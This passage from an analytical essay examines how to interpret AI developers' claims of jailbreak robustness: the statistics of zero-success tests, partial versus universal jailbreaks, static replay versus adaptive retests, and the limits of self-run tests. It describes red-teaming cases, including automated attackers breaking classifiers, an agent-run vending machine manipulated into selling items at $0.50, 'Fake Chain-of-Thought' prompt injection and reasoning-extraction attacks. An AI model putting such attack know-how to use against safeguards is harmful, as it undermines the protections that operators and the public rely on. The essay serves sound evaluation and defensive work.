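The rule for ending a test can matter as much as its size. Suppose 0.5% of attacks on the publisher's chatbot succeed. The publisher runs a campaign of 300 attempts, finds a success, retrains the classifier and runs another campaign of 300 new attempts. Even if the retraining never helps, each campaign has a 22% chance of finding no successes, and ten campaigns have a 92% chance of including at least one such result. If the publisher reports only that campaign, its claim will be true but misleading. A zero-success claim should therefore also state how many campaigns came before it and what they found.

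A claim can also be narrow because it covers only one technique. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak behind the June export controls "in over 99% of cases". That figure does not measure how hard it would be to find a different jailbreak.

### No universal jailbreak, but many single ones

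A customer could have forty tricks, each of which reveals the ending of one of the publisher's forty novels and fails on the rest. The customer would then know all forty endings, but the publisher could still truthfully announce that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison raised this problem in February 2025, when Anthropic published its first results. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the ten questions would still have shown worrying gaps in the protection. The results for the automatically written attacks support his argument, since 4.4% of the 10,000 prompts, or about 440, got through.

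The later tests recorded partial successes more carefully. Cunningham and colleagues defined a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. The testers behind the January 2026 claim found one such vulnerability. An attack could therefore get answers to seven of the eight questions without making the claim about universal jailbreaks false.

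The claim about Fable 5.1 rules out even less. Franco's tree search succeeded on 685 of 7,826 harmful requests to the same model, but perhaps none of these successes was of critical severity. Many of Franco's requests did not involve weapons or hacking, and his tests left out some of the finished product's protections.

### The statistics of zero

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, the test would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large n the bound is roughly 3/n.

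| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But even at a rate of 0.03%, a customer who made 10,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Real attackers may also make many more attempts than the testers did. Suppose the publisher makes 10,000 attempts, its customers later make a million similar ones, and exactly one of the 1,010,000 succeeds. There is a 99% chance that the successful attempt is a customer's, so the publisher would probably record zero successes even though the chatbot had a weakness that someone was going to find.

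The bounds in the table are too low if the attempts are not independent. Say the publisher's 10,000 attempts came from 100 sessions of 100 attempts each. Attempts in the same session may build on the same idea and so tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, all the attempts in a session have the same outcome. The test then contains only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is nearly 3%, about a hundred times the bound for 10,000 independent attempts.

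Most sessions fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle the same problem by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per session and ρ measures how similar the attempts within a session are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With 100 attempts per session and a ρ of 0.1, the 10,000 attempts are equivalent to about 917 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.33%. The publisher can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes, because every attempt had the same outcome. It would have to use results from an easier target on which the attacker sometimes succeeded.

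### The average attack and the best attack

Even a correct bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. Suppose one odd sentence makes the chatbot reveal any ending, but the publisher's attacker would come up with it only once in a million attempts. A test of 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of missing it. The bound of 0.03% would be correct, because this attacker's true success rate is 0.0001%. But a customer who discovered the sentence could use it every time, and if they posted it online, so could everyone else.

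The average success rate of a random mix of attacks is therefore a poor guide to what an adversary can do, because an adversary looks for the best attack and then repeats it. In Franco's results for Fable 5, fixed disguises worked in only 17 of 46,956 attempts, while tree search broke the model on 5% of requests. A tester who picked 1,000 of the disguised attempts at random would have had a 69% chance of seeing no successes and could then have reported an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate.

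### From "none found" to "robust"

To conclude that a system is robust because a test found no jailbreak, one has to accept roughly five premises:

1. The attacker would probably have found a jailbreak if there was one.
2. The system in the test was the one that people can use.
3. Any jailbreaks that did not count as successes are not dangerous.
4. Adversaries will not search much harder than the testers did.
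5. The test covered the kinds of attack that adversaries will use.

#### Whether the attacker was good enough

A weak attacker may find no flaws even in poor safeguards. This is a growing problem for human testing. 智东西 reports that human testers had increasing difficulty finding serious flaws in Anthropic's safeguards in the time available.

The best reply is to test the attacker on known weaknesses. The publisher could make twenty copies of its chatbot and plant a different flaw in each, without telling the people who run the attacker what the flaws are. If the attacker finds 18 of the 20, its detection rate for flaws of this kind is about 90%. Software engineers use the same method, called fault seeding, to estimate how many bugs their tests have missed.

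The meaning of a zero depends heavily on the detection rate. Suppose that before the test, the publisher saw an 80% chance that its chatbot had a serious jailbreak. If the attacker would find such a jailbreak 90% of the time, a result of zero lowers that probability to 29%. If the attacker would find one only 30% of the time, the probability falls to 74%.

The publisher can plant only flaws it has thought of, and these may be easier to find than natural ones. It could also restore an old version of the chatbot with a jailbreak that took people weeks to discover, and see whether the attacker finds it. Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with its bug bounty was partly a test of this kind. Anvil always matched or beat the best human jailbreak, so if it finds no jailbreaks in a future test, that would be stronger evidence of robustness than the same result from an attacker with no such record. However,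 the comparison cannot measure how well Anvil finds weaknesses that everyone has missed.

#### Whether the test matched the product

A developer can change a system after testing it, or test it with some protections switched off. Testing the exact version that customers will use would avoid this, but outsiders can seldom check whether a developer did so. The tested version can also be easier to break than the released one. If a developer turns off account suspensions for its own attacker and the attacker still has zero successes, the released chatbot should be at least as hard to break.

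#### Whether the uncounted jailbreaks are harmless

Developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks for good reasons. 智东西 says they may expose structural flaws in a classifier and are easier to use at scale. A non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would also gain little from a jailbreak that answers one question in eight.

This reasoning is weaker in cybersecurity, where a single working exploit against widely used software can do great damage. It also assumes that the attacker has only one jailbreak. Someone with four partial jailbreaks, each of which works on two different questions, could get answers to all eight. A developer can answer most of this objection by reporting partial successes alongside the claim of zero successes, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their high-risk vulnerabilities.

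#### Whether adversaries will search harder

Testers usually can't spend as much as adversaries, who may number in the thousands. When Anthropic opened its classifiers to public testing for a week in 2025, 13,960 people took part.

The best reply is that testers have advantages that adversaries lack. Anthropic points out that, outside a test, it can investigate users who repeatedly set off its classifiers and update the classifiers in response. An adversary who needs thousands of blocked requests to find a jailbreak may therefore lose access before finding one. Such monitoring is less of an obstacle to someone who has several accounts or can copy an existing jailbreak.

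#### Whether the test covered the right attacks

Coverage is the hardest of the five premises to defend, because adversaries can choose their attack after seeing the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

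A developer can respond by using several very different attackers. If people and an automated system search separately and keep finding the same jailbreaks, there are probably fewer left to find. If they find mostly different ones, a third attacker would probably find more. Ecologists use this idea to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next.

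Anthropic's comparison of attack strategies covered 54 strategies, of which 30 appeared in both the human and Anvil samples, 18 only in the human sample and six only in Anvil's. People had therefore used 48 strategies and Anvil 36. Anvil's sample contained 30 of the 48 human strategies, or 62.5%. If it also contained 62.5% of all the strategies that exist, the total would be 36 / 0.625, or about 58, and the two samples together would have missed about four.

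This calculation is only an illustration, and four is almost certainly too low. The formula assumes that the two searches were independent, but people and Anvil shared many starting ideas. Anvil's operators can suggest opening strategies that people have already used, and Claude has probably read about well-known jailbreaks in its training data. These shared ideas increase the overlap and make the two samples look more complete than they are. Suppose ten of the 30 shared strategies were in Anvil's sample only because its operators had suggested them. Without those ten, Anvil would have found 26 strategies and shared 20, and the estimate would rise to 48 × 26 / 20, or about 62. The number still missing would rise from about four to about eight.

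Some strategies are also much easier to think of than others. If the 30 shared strategies were all obvious, people and Anvil had no overlap among the harder ones, and the data would put no upper limit on how many hard strategies remain undiscovered. The estimate also counts strategies rather than jailbreaks, and a single missing strategy could unlock every question or none.

### The first classifiers and the public challenge

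The bounty on the first classifiers and the public trial of February 2025 are the clearest test of a zero-success claim, because they were similar in size but had different results. The bounty offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and no participant found one in an estimated 3,000 hours. If the rule of three applies to hours of work as it does to attempts, this result is consistent with any rate up to about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

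On February 3, 2025, Anthropic opened the updated version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days later it announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, so a five-day trial would again have ended with zero successes. Four participants passed all eight on the sixth and seventh days.

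Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline, because the participant had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question and make substantial changes for some of the others. The remaining two obtained detailed answers to all eight questions with methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal. The number of successes was therefore one, two or four, depending on the definition.

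The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the trial. One universal jailbreak in that time is well within the limit of one per 1,000 hours implied by the bounty. It would have been right to conclude from the bounty result that universal jailbreaks are rare and hard to find, but wrong to conclude that the version Anthropic opened to the public had none.

The trial cannot establish whether the prototype also had a universal jailbreak that the bounty missed. The updated version refused fewer harmless questions, which may have made it easier to attack. Participants also had an automated grader that showed them whether each answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic notes that a criminal would have to find this out by trying to follow the instructions, which takes far longer. The company left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep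 working on a weakness once they had found it.

The UK AI Security Institute has since found universal jailbreaks for classifiers of this kind with a fully automated attack.

### The classifiers that followed

Anthropic's next classifiers had a better record, though the difference is less certain than it looks from the raw figures. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced separate checks of the request and the reply with an "exchange classifier" that reads the two together. They then added an initial classifier that uses little compute, so that a stronger one has to read only suspicious exchanges. The final version also uses probes, which check the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content.

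| System | Queries from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Anthropic correctly describes the final version's rate as the lowest of any technique it has evaluated, but the rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the final version had been as weak as the two-stage system, testers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with a 48% chance of finding no more than one. Even if it had been as weak as the older design, that chance would have been 12%.

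The zero for universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence still. Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the older design. At that rate, testers would find none in 198,000 queries about 32% of the time. So the January 2026 result would be unsurprising even if the new classifiers were no better against universal jailbreaks than the old ones. These calculations treat queries as independent, and clustering would make the evidence weaker. But the later testers may have known more about how to beat such classifiers, which would make their failure to find one stronger evidence of robustness.

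For the two-stage system, whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depended on who attacked it. In the bounty, no single jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. The bounty's zero was accurate for its participants, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the system had no universal jailbreaks. The claim for the final version is therefore much stronger if experts with similar tools also attacked it.

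The three universal jailbreaks that Anvil found in Anthropic's biology safeguards do not necessarily contradict the January claim. Anvil may have faced different classifiers, and its tests used a looser definition of "universal".

### 225 hours of expert work and a few hours of Anvil

The most recent of the three claims of zero successes comes from cybersecurity. 智东西 reports that two outside expert teams spent more than 225 hours and sent more than 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. By the rule of three, finding none in 225 hours rules out only rates above about one universal jailbreak per 75 hours, and a patient criminal could easily work for that long.

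Each cyberattack takes many requests, so the figure of 42,000 requests overstates the number of attempts. One of Anthropic's benchmarks, ExploitBench V8, contains 41 tasks in which the target has to exploit past flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Against a guarded Opus 5, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task. At that rate, 42,000 requests would cover only 15 tasks. If the experts made the equivalent of 15 full attempts, the 95% upper bound on their success rate would be about 18%. This is a rough illustration because people may need fewer messages than Anvil, but the right value of n is certainly far below 42,000.

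Anvil then broke the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and guarded model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each. It also succeeded on every task from ExploitBench and from a set of Firefox tests that the experts had failed.

These 24 breaks alone do not refute the claim that the experts found no universal jailbreak, or even show that one exists, because Anvil may have used a different method for each combination. The experts had also broken some of the individual tasks, even after Anthropic excluded cases in which a helper model had done part of the work. To show that a universal jailbreak exists, Anthropic would have to take the method from one of Anvil's breaks and get it to work on many other tasks with only small changes.

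But the absence of a universal jailbreak is much less reassuring against an attacker like Anvil. A universal jailbreak is dangerous mainly because it spares people the work of finding a new method for every request, so it is of little use to an attacker that can find a new method in a few hours. Even if every task took three and a half hours and Anvil worked on one at a time, it could break forty in less than six days.

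## Robustness measured after the safeguards have been changed

When an attacker succeeds with a jailbreak or prompt injection, the developer usually repairs the safeguards and tests them again. In July 2026, OpenAI described an attack by GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were still being tested at the time of its report.

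The easiest way to check such a repair is to send the same three attacks again. If they fail, the agent can now resist those three, but GPT-Red might find a fourth in just a few more rounds.

OpenAI's chat models go through the same cycle. According to the *GPT-5.6* system card, OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the gap and retests. It also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks for more than 700,000 GPU hours, and planned to continue automated red-teaming while people used the model.

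### Why old attacks overstate the gain

Suppose fifty attacks, all questions in French, have made the publisher's chatbot reveal endings. The publisher retrains its classifier on these attacks, and the classifier might learn any of three rules.

| What the classifier learns to block | The fifty recorded attacks | New questions in French | Questions in Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those fifty wordings | Fail | Work | Work |
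| Questions about endings in French | Fail | Fail | Work |
| Questions about endings in any language | Fail | Fail | Fail |

If the publisher only sends the fifty attacks again, it cannot tell which rule the classifier has learned, because they fail in every case.

A new classifier can do very well in this kind of retest even if it is no better than the old one. Suppose two classifiers each miss 1% of attacks, but their mistakes are unrelated. An attacker makes 10,000 attempts against the first and succeeds 100 times. About 99 of those 100 attacks would fail against the second, which looks like a huge improvement, but 10,000 new attempts against the second would also succeed about 100 times. The retest uses only attacks that the first classifier missed, so almost any different classifier will do better on them. Two versions from the same developer probably share many weaknesses, which makes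 the false gain smaller.

Chance can exaggerate the gain further if the chatbot's answers to the same message vary. If each of the fifty attacks works 40% of the time, only about 20 will work again, even if nobody has repaired the chatbot. The publisher should therefore resend the attacks to both the old and new versions and compare the results.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built an open-source system of layered safeguards. Existing attacks had a 0% success rate against it on a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. They then designed a new attack that defeats the layers in stages, and it succeeded on 71% of the requests. It still succeeded on 33% when they prepared it without access to the target system.

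### Anthropic's three measurements

Static replay sends a fixed set of recorded attacks to the new safeguards. In an adaptive retest, the attacker sees how the safeguards respond and looks for a way around them. A developer can also measure how often real users get past them. 智东西 reports that Anthropic did all three for the classifiers that keep a model's reasoning hidden from its users.

| Measurement | Earlier classifiers | Later classifiers |
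|---|---|---|
| Static replay: share of attacks that the classifiers missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive attack: requests before half of Anvil's sessions produced a substantial leak | Baseline | About three times as many |
| Real traffic on Opus 5: success rate of reasoning extraction | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Real traffic on Fable 5.1: success rate of reasoning extraction | 33.8% | 0% |

The adaptive tests covered Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but only Fable 5.1 also has a result from real traffic.

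All the measurements improved, but by very different amounts. In static replay, the share of missed attacks fell by almost 99%. Anvil needed three times as many requests, which would mean that each request's chance of success fell by only about 67% if that chance were the same for every request. Anvil's requests are not that uniform, but the gap is large and in the direction one would expect if the new classifiers fit the recorded attacks better than they fit new ones.

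Fable 5.1's reasoning can still be extracted, despite the zero among real users. Anvil produced substantial leaks in half of its sessions against the model's current classifiers, though it needed more requests to do so. The real users were probably less skilled or less persistent than Anvil. The zero is also hard to interpret because 智东西 does not give the sample size. Zero successes in 3,000 independent attempts would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 0.1%, while zero in 30 would put it at nearly 10%.

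#### The library of 79 sessions

Anthropic sped up the adaptive test with a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. The tasks come from mathematics, science and programming. Anvil starts from the old strategy but can change its messages in response to the target, which a static replay does not allow. The library cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours, and the safeguard versions ranked in the same order as before.

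A correct ranking is enough to choose between two classifiers, but not to estimate how long a new attacker would need. Because the strategies in the library worked against earlier safeguards, the tests may share some of static replay's bias. New classifiers might be strong against every strategy in the library but weak against one that nobody has tried. Anvil could then use thousands of requests on an old strategy when a search from scratch would have found the new one sooner. The threefold increase may therefore be too optimistic. Anthropic could check this by occasionally running the full search and adding any new strategies to the library.

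#### Who is attacking

The success rate in real traffic can change without any change to the safeguards. In an invented example, users make 1,000 attempts to extract a model's reasoning in a month. An organised group makes 300 of them and succeeds 55% of the time, while everyone else succeeds 3% of the time, so the overall success rate is 18.6%. If the group then cuts its attempts to 76 and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 8.1%. The example reproduces the fall on Opus 5 without any improvement in the classifiers.

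Organised groups try to extract a model's reasoning for distillation, which means training one model on another's output to copy its abilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns that often use networks of fraudulent accounts. When a developer closes such a network, the mix of attackers changes, which may change the success rate of those who remain.

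The developer also has to notice a leak or harmful answer before counting it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method, used by Anthropic since June 2026, in which the model assesses after each of its replies whether the conversation was safe. On Fable 5, this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger but more expensive check flagged as potentially harmful, and it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. If a company introduced such a monitor between two measurements, its recorded rate of misuse could rise even as its safeguards improved.

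### Several repairs at once

Anthropic warns that it made other improvements to its defences in the same period, so it cannot attribute the fall seen in real traffic to Anvil alone. It also points out that the classifiers' results in Anvil's tests and in real traffic improved together. This is some evidence that the tests measure something relevant to real attacks, but any measurements that improve over the same few months would be correlated, whatever the cause.

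The other improvements may have mattered a lot. In October 2026, Anthropic said that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, gives the same range for reasoning in particular, with 10 to 100 times less extracted than before. The fall in the success rate on Opus 5, from 18.6% to 8.1%, would by itself reduce the amount harvested by only 56%. If the two figures cover similar periods, the rest of the reduction must have come from fewer attempts, smaller leaks or larger improvements on other models.

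OpenAI had a similar result with the same difficulty. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the success rate for extracting protected reasoning in an internal red-teaming benchmark fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Besides changing the model, OpenAI added two protections around it. Classifiers now look for leaked reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools. And if a user edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that came after it, which limits what an attacker can gain from rewriting a conversation's history.

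A developer could separate such effects by testing the changes in different combinations. With a new model, a new classifier and a new API rule, there are eight combinations of old and new parts. Testing even two of them would help. If the new model without the other changes already had an attack success rate near 0.2%, the classifier and the API rule would have contributed little on this benchmark, though they might still stop other attacks.

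Real traffic is harder to divide this way. A company could give the new classifier to a random half of its accounts and compare the halves over the same month. This would remove the effect of changes in who was attacking, but an attacker with many accounts would soon notice that some were easier to exploit. The company would also leave half its accounts with the weaker protection for a month, which would be hard to justify if the harm were serious.

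### Training a model on its attacker's work

OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.3. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct prompt injection that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", after the reasoning a model writes before it answers. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

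The fall from 95% is good evidence that OpenAI closed a serious gap. It is weaker evidence of general robustness, because OpenAI already knew about this class of attack and could train against it. GPT-5.6 Sol is also more capable than GPT-5.1, and Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets tend to be harder to jailbreak, so some of the improvement might have happened without GPT-Red.

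GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate comes from unfamiliar test environments, so the model cannot simply have memorised the right answers. But the attacker, GPT-Red, had also produced attacks for the model's training. GPT-Red had finished its own training before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6, so only the defender had trained against its opponent, although GPT-Red could still revise its messages during a test. A rate of 0.05% would be much more impressive if OpenAI trained GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 Sol and then repeated the test. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red.

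Testing with a second attacker would show whether the chatbot's defences extend beyond the attacker it was trained against. Suppose attackers A and B can each get the chatbot to reveal the endings of 30 of the publisher's 40 novels, and the publisher trains it on A's attacks until A succeeds with only one. If B then succeeds with only three, the chatbot has learned something general about protecting endings, but if B still succeeds with 28, it has mostly learned to recognise A's attacks. Testing with A alone would give the same result in both cases.

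The success rates of 11% to nearly 50% in OpenAI's hardest tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that the truth lies between these extremes. Measuring how much the training with GPT-Red helped would require comparing these rates with those of an otherwise identical model trained without it.

Anthropic gave British and American government testers successive versions of its classifiers, and the testers found vulnerabilities before and after release. Such testers bring ideas that the developer may not have trained on. Once the developer uses their findings to repair the classifiers, the testers are no longer independent of training, and repeating their attacks is a static replay. The next retest therefore needs new attacks or new attackers.

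#### The effect on ordinary use

A repair can also reduce the attack success rate by making the model less useful. OpenAI found that this had not happened to GPT-5.6, based on tests of general ability and tasks designed to detect unnecessary refusals.

The finding is plausible, because GPT-Red's self-play also rewarded the defenders for completing the user's task. But OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for the tests, so readers can't tell how small a loss the tests would have detected. For example, a model might refuse only 1% more requests overall but 20% more from people who work in computer security.

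### Fable 5 from launch to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the month before, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It also gave the classifiers a much wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* (Bansal) reports that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak.

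According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic at first altered the model's behaviour on questions about AI research without telling users. Within two days, by June 11, it had switched to using a classifier for these questions, as it already did for other subjects.

Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots in which the model appeared to give information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a known weakness of nearly all language models, and that the separate classifiers still worked. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent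 use had found no sign that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

If Anthropic was right about the content, Pliny got past the model's refusals but received no seriously dangerous help. The screenshots alone could not show whether the classifiers would have stopped a more dangerous request. Finding out would have required trying the same method on such requests, using the finished product with all its protections switched on. The review of recent use is weaker evidence, since it could find only misuse that Anthropic's monitoring was able to recognise.

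Anthropic traces the June 12 export controls that led to the model's withdrawal to the separate report by Amazon researchers, not to the public dispute. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate an exploit in only one case, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

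Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier against this behaviour. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The safeguards had had an unusually wide safety margin since launch, and the new classifier blocked an even wider range of requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

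The new classifier blocked Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, but this was a retest with a known attack, so it has the weaknesses of a static replay even if Anthropic varied the wording. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could also find the same vulnerabilities, so the user may get much the same help as before unless Opus 4.8 refuses. The 99% figure therefore measures how well Anthropic closed this route to Fable 5, but it is weak evidence of how much harder it became to find those vulnerabilities with Anthropic's products.

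This matters less if, as Anthropic argued, many models could find the vulnerabilities. But then the new classifier also prevented little harm, and its extra interruptions for programmers are harder to justify. The stronger argument for the classifier is that the technique might also have worked on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find.

Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards in the other direction. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the updated biology classifier blocks many fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. The name "Fable 5" has therefore covered at least four sets of safeguards: those at launch, those after the change for AI research, those of July 1 and those with the updated biology classifier.

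### What a retest has to hold fixed

To measure the effect of a single repair, testers have to keep everything else the same, including the tasks, the attacking model, the strategies and feedback they give it, the attack budget, the judge and the success threshold. They also need to retest the old safeguards alongside the new ones, since an old result may come from a weaker attacker. Franco could not say how much of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came from the models, because the attacker had changed as well.

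Testers should run the same attacking model with the same budget against both versions of the product, but they must let it write new attacks for each. If a better attacker has become available, they can run it too. Results from the old attacker then show the effect of the repair, and results from the new one give a better idea of how well the product would withstand attacks today.

Once the developer changes part of the system, the old figure describes a system that customers no longer use. A new model may be vulnerable to attacks that failed on its predecessor, sometimes because it is more capable. For example, if the publisher's old model could not read Welsh, it would not have revealed any endings in response to questions in Welsh, but a new model that reads Welsh might.

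Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation, can have a similar effect. The publisher might add an instruction to discuss plots in more depth. The model and the classifier would stay the same, but the chatbot might start to reveal clues that it used to withhold. If a test the week before had found no successful attacks, that result would not apply to the chatbot with its new prompt.

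Whether an earlier robustness claim still holds after a classifier changes depends on the change. If a developer adds a classifier that can only block, and blocked messages get no answer, then any series of messages that gets through the new system would also have worked on the old one. An earlier claim that no attacks succeeded would then still be a fair guide to the same kinds of attack. This does not hold when the developer replaces or loosens a classifier, because the new version may let through messages that the old one stopped. Fable 5's July classifier is a mixed case, since a different model answers the requests it blocks.

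Developers make such changes often. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change in response to feedback and experience. OpenAI published its 0.05% prompt-injection figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a later OpenAI system card, evaluates Sol's safeguards again. Anyone who quotes the July figure for a later version assumes that the updates did not affect robustness to prompt injection.

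A company can't repeat a 1,000-hour bug bounty every time it adjusts a classifier. It could run a static replay after every change to catch weaknesses that have reopened, and a short adaptive test, like Anvil's three-hour library, on each new classifier. A new model would need a full search from scratch, because the strategies in the library come from attacks on earlier models.

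## Why a test run by the developer is hard to check

Readers of a robustness claim rarely know whether the developer repeated a few old attacks or ran a full new search. They also depend on the developer for most of the other facts they need to interpret the result.

The argument against trusting a developer's own test is that a low attack success rate could come from a strong defence or a weak test, and readers cannot tell which. The rate depends on the attacker, the judge, the attack budget and the version of the target. The developer chooses all four, publishes few details about them and benefits from a good result.

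Small choices can greatly change the result. Suppose a thorough test of the publisher's chatbot would extract the endings of 16 of its 40 novels. The publisher instead uses an older attacker, a strict judge, a small attack budget and a version of the chatbot with an extra filter. If each choice halves the number of endings extracted, the publisher reports only one out of 40. It could give a respectable reason for every choice and might not have meant to mislead anyone.

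However, these choices affect the results whoever runs the test, and an outsider may use a weaker attacker than the developer does. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, according to its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, reported that Anvil found three universal jailbreaks for its biology classifiers and broke its cybersecurity safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model. The two organisations defined success differently and may have tested different safeguards, but Anthropic seems to have run the harder test.

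Developers also don't always choose everything themselves. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a contest designed by others, and Anthropic has invited government testers and bounty participants who choose their own attacks. But OpenAI ran the scenarios on its own copy of the contest, so readers still have to trust the scores it reported.

A developer can gain a great deal from a good result. While Fable 5 was under export controls in June 2026, Willison quoted a report by the news site Axios that one way out was to make sure Anthropic's models couldn't be jailbroken, though this might be impossible. But a developer also loses if its testers miss a jailbreak that surfaces after release. A minor one was enough to take Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks. This gives the company a strong reason to test well, but a much weaker reason to publish everything it finds.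 Its interest in a good result is therefore a stronger reason to doubt its announcements than to doubt its engineers' work.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported successful attacks on their own models. OpenAI says GPT-Red can break nearly all the models it has faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. It also published success rates of up to nearly 50% in its hardest tests against GPT-5.6, the newer model it was promoting as the repaired version. Anthropic reported leaks from the classifiers it was using at the time. According to 智东西, it also acknowledged that the worst leaks found by people and by Anvil were about equally severe, which makes Anvil look less impressive.

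These admissions are good evidence that neither company hides all its bad results, but weaker evidence that they publish all of them, since readers see only the ones the companies chose to publish. Anthropic's admissions also help advertise Anvil, and a later result of zero successes will look better if the attacker has a reputation for breaking everything.

Developers' figures still have some value. There is usually little reason to doubt a company that reports a flaw in its own product, but readers have to take much more on trust when it reports that it looked for flaws and found none.

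### What outsiders lack

Outsiders cannot check a result by repeating the test, because only OpenAI can run GPT-Red. The company keeps GPT-Red internal, and separate from the models it sells, so that the malicious skills it trained into the attacker do not reach real adversaries.

Anvil runs on Claude, which anyone can pay to use, but Claude's safeguards blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions when Anthropic left them on. At that rate, an outsider would have to start about 33 sessions to get one through. The sessions that got through would also be a biased sample, because those that look least like attacks are the most likely to avoid being blocked.

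In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a programme that lets vetted cybersecurity professionals test its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Other outsiders can use an open-weight model as the attacker, as Franco did, but open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed ones.

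Outsiders can also lose their accounts. A researcher who sends thousands of forbidden requests looks much like a criminal, and the developer decides how to treat the researcher. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary security bounty, which covers its code and infrastructure, and asks researchers to report them by email. In the bounty's rules, it also reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith. A university team may not want to risk an account that its other projects depend on.

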